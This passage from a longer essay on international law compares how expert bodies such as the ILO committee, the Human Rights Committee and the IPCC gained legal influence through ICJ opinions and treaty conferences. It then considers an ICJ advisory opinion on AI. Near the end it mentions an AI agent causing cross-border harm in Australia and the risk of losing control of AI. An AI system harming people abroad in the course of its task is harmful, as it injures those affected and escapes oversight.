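In *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the Court held by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike. It also found that the experts' statements are not themselves state practice. Most parties had accepted the experts' reading, but others had objected, so there was no agreement among all the parties, which the Court would have had to take into account. The Court could still give the experts' reading great weight as supplementary evidence under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention.

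The opinion settled only part of the long-running dispute over the right to strike, because the Court expressly left open the scope of the right and the conditions for using it. Mishra (2026), in *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*, nevertheless describes the dispute as settled. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice* argues that the protection extends to some political strikes and some strikes in support of other workers, though employers may well disagree.

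In both the Diallo and strike cases, the Court first reached its own conclusion and then found that the experts agreed, so it is hard to tell whether their opinion changed either result. Expert opinions could matter more in a close case. They probably also affect arguments outside court, because a government that rejects a committee's reading now has to consider that the Court may agree with the committee.

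### How states adopted the climate panel's methods

Climate scientists gained influence mainly through governments. Two UN agencies created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, before any climate treaty existed. The IPCC assesses research and publishes methods for estimating greenhouse gas emissions, but it cannot order any state to use them.

Governments need common methods for estimating emissions because they cannot measure every source directly. Officials usually multiply the amount of an activity by its emissions per unit. If a country has a million dairy cows and each emits 100 kilograms of methane a year, the herd emits 100,000 tonnes. A government that chose a lower figure per cow could report lower emissions without changing its farms.

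The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required industrialized countries to use methods that the IPCC had accepted and the parties had agreed on. Article 13 of the 2015 Paris Agreement extended this approach to all its parties. At their 2018 meeting in Katowice, the parties decided that each of them "shall use" the IPCC's 2006 guidelines. The same technique, incorporation by reference, gave the voluntary Codex food standards their force in trade law.

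The parties also had to choose how to compare different gases. Methane traps much more heat than carbon dioxide but leaves the air sooner. By the IPCC's 2013 figures, a tonne of methane has the warming effect of about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years, or 84 tonnes over 20 years. The herd's emissions would count as 2.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide on the 100-year measure and 8.4 million on the 20-year measure. The parties chose the 100-year measure. Scientists can calculate both numbers, but choosing between them means deciding how much warming in the near future matters.

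The parties also control updates, because a later version of the guidelines becomes obligatory only if they agree to it. When the IPCC refined its methods in 2019, the parties made the refinement optional. An AI treaty could treat the national safety institutes' test methods the same way, though governments might then block a better test because their own companies' models failed it.

### How 1.5 °C became the main goal

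The Paris Agreement commits its parties to holding global warming "well below 2 °C" and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5 °C. A government could read the lower number as little more than a hope. The parties asked the IPCC to study the difference, and its 2018 report projected, for example, that warming would destroy a further 70 to 90 percent of coral reefs at 1.5 °C and more than 99 percent at 2 °C. But this research cannot determine how much a government should spend to save the reefs.

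At Glasgow in 2021, the parties recognized that the effects of climate change would be much smaller at 1.5 °C and resolved to pursue further efforts to stay within that limit. They did so again in Dubai two years later. They adopted both decisions by consensus, whereas the OPCW's members narrowed the police exception by a divided vote.

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. Law students from Pacific islands had proposed the request, and Vanuatu's government led the campaign for it. Climate Case Chart's *Request for an advisory opinion on the obligations of States* records that the Assembly adopted it by consensus in March 2023. The Court answered unanimously on July 23, 2025. UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025* counts this as only the fifth of the Court's 29 advisory opinions to be unanimous,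 although it came with 12 separate opinions.

The judges met with IPCC scientists before the hearings and relied mainly on the IPCC's reports, which the participants accepted as the best available science. According to IISD's *Highlights and images for 23 July 2025* (2025), the Court stressed the IPCC's role at the start of its opinion.

The Court treated the Glasgow and Dubai decisions as subsequent agreements about the meaning of the Paris Agreement, and concluded that 1.5 °C had become the parties' primary temperature goal. This reading is reasonable because the parties singled out 1.5 °C after reading the evidence and no longer treated the two temperature goals alike. A skeptic could still object that the Glasgow wording is close to the original promise to pursue efforts toward 1.5 °C, so it may not have changed the order of the two goals.

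The Court held that this required each government's climate plan under the Paris Agreement to reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and the plans together to be capable of meeting the 1.5 °C goal. States write these plans themselves, and some had argued that the content was almost entirely up to them. The Court left governments free to choose how to meet the requirements, for example by taxing fuel or closing coal plants.

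The Court also found that customary law requires states to take reasonable care to prevent significant harm to the climate. This duty binds states whether or not they belong to a climate treaty, so it still applies to the United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

### What an AI body would need

The experts in both fields worked with treaties that already bound states. Because Australia had joined the Covenant, the Human Rights Committee could say that Tasmania's law violated it. The IPCC's methods became obligatory because treaties required states to report their emissions. The UN's AI Panel has no treaty to work with and no mandate to interpret one.

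The committees also had many chances to apply the same rule. The Human Rights Committee decided one complaint after another, building up interpretations that lawyers could cite and judges could test. The ILO's experts reviewed governments' labor laws for decades. An AI committee would need a similar supply of real cases, from complaints or regular national reports. A panel that publishes one general survey a year would have few chances to explain how a rule applies to a power grid or a hospital.

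Even then, a body with more authority has to take up the interpretation. A court can do this, but it may take a long time. The Human Rights Committee began work in 1977, and the International Court of Justice first spoke of giving the Committee's interpretations great weight 33 years later. A meeting of states can act much faster. Governments approved the IPCC's first emissions guidelines in 1994 and referred to its methods in the Kyoto Protocol three years later, although the protocol did not take effect until 2005.

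The conference under the Council of Europe's AI convention could take this faster route once the treaty is in force, since it can recommend interpretations. An expert group could study how human oversight works in practice, and the parties could then agree on what "adequate" oversight requires. But governments will probably find it harder to agree on how closely people must supervise an AI system than on how to count methane.

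These histories may also make success look more likely than it is. Many UN committees have published interpretations that no court has cited and few governments have read. A treaty and decades of work give an expert body a chance to influence the law, but governments can keep ignoring it if no court or conference endorses its interpretations.

### Asking the Court about AI

The General Assembly could request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice under Article 96 of the UN Charter, without waiting for an AI treaty. A group of governments would draft the question and negotiate support for it, and the Assembly would vote. The Court would then invite written statements, hold hearings and publish its answer. It may refuse a request for compelling reasons, but it has never refused one from the Assembly.

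No state can veto a General Assembly request for an advisory opinion at any stage. United Nations University's *Referral of questions of international law to the ICJ* describes the 2008 request on Kosovo as a response to deadlock in the Security Council. The Assembly's 1994 request about nuclear weapons passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, although most of the nuclear powers opposed it. The United States therefore could not block a question about AI by voting against it. Governments would find it harder to dismiss an answer if the Assembly had asked by consensus, as it did on climate.

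No government appears to have formally proposed such a request on AI, but legal scholars have developed arguments that the Court could consider. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which governments should not delay protection against irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. They consider this principle part of general international law, so it would bind even states that have not signed an AI treaty.

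The climate opinion gives this argument some support. The Court treated precaution as part of the care that states must take to prevent serious harm, and said that scientific uncertainty does not justify delay. But lawyers still disagree about whether the precautionary principle is itself a binding rule. The evidence on AI is also much less settled than the reports the judges could rely on in the climate case, which almost nobody in the courtroom disputed. Druzin and his co-authors acknowledge that scientists do not agree on the probability of extinction from AI, and the UN's AI Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

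A question about AI that affects other countries, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia, would be easier to answer. The Assembly could ask what care a state must take to stop AI developed on its territory from causing serious harm abroad. The Court could say whether its rules on preventing harm cover software as well as air and river pollution, whether they require governments to supervise private developers, and how much risk a government may accept when experts disagree.

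Military AI could be another subject. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the UN General Assembly affirmed that the Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law apply to autonomous weapons. It did the same for military AI more generally in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024). Neither resolution settles how much control a soldier must have over a weapon that chooses its own target, and the Court could interpret the existing rules of war on that point.

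The wording of the question would matter greatly. Harrison writes that supporters of the climate request framed it broadly so that the Court could consider all the relevant law, though some states wanted a narrower answer. But a broad question may produce an answer too general to use. ESIL's *In a general manner* discusses Judge Yusuf's complaint that the Court had reformulated the climate question. He thought the Assembly wanted to know what follows when particular states' breaches harm more vulnerable ones.

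The 1996 nuclear weapons opinion shows the risk of asking the Court too broad a question. The Assembly asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The judges split seven to seven, and the president cast the deciding vote. The Court found that using the weapons would generally be unlawful, but could not say whether this held in the case governments cared about most, extreme self-defense when a state's survival was at stake. If the Assembly asked whether superintelligence is lawful, the Court might give a similarly incomplete answer, and a company or government could cite the gap as permission.

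An opinion also could not replace rules that states have yet to write. The Court might hold that governments must supervise dangerous training runs, but it would have no legal basis for setting the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. It also could not interpret the term "human control" when the treaty containing it does not yet exist. It could describe the duty of care without deciding whether the United States had breached it in the Australian case, which would require detailed evidence of what American officials knew and did.

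The International Court of Justice cannot force states to follow its advisory opinions. In 2019 it advised that the United Kingdom should end its administration of the Chagos Islands, and the British government replied that the opinion was not binding. Diplomatic pressure continued, and in 2025 the United Kingdom signed a treaty to hand the islands to Mauritius. After the Court's opinion on climate change, Vanuatu and many other states sponsored a follow-up draft in the UN General Assembly, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026). An advisory opinion on AI would probably need similar campaigning to have much effect.

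Time is a bigger problem for AI than for climate. The International Court of Justice took 28 months to answer the climate request and 30 months to answer the one on strikes, although the ILO had asked it to act urgently. The Court can move faster, though. Its *The General Assembly of the United Nations requests an advisory opinion* (2024) records a December 2024 request about Israel's obligations toward the UN and other organizations in the occupied Palestinian territory, which the Court answered ten months later. If the Assembly asked about AI in early 2027, an answer might come between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. Evidence about particular models would be out of date by then, so the Assembly would do better to ask about duties that apply whatever a model can do.

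In the test dispute, the Assembly could ask the Court, without State A's consent, whether human control requires a chance to intervene before the model acts. An answer in State B's favor would not oblige State A to change its grid, but State B could then ask the treaty's parties to adopt the Court's reading.
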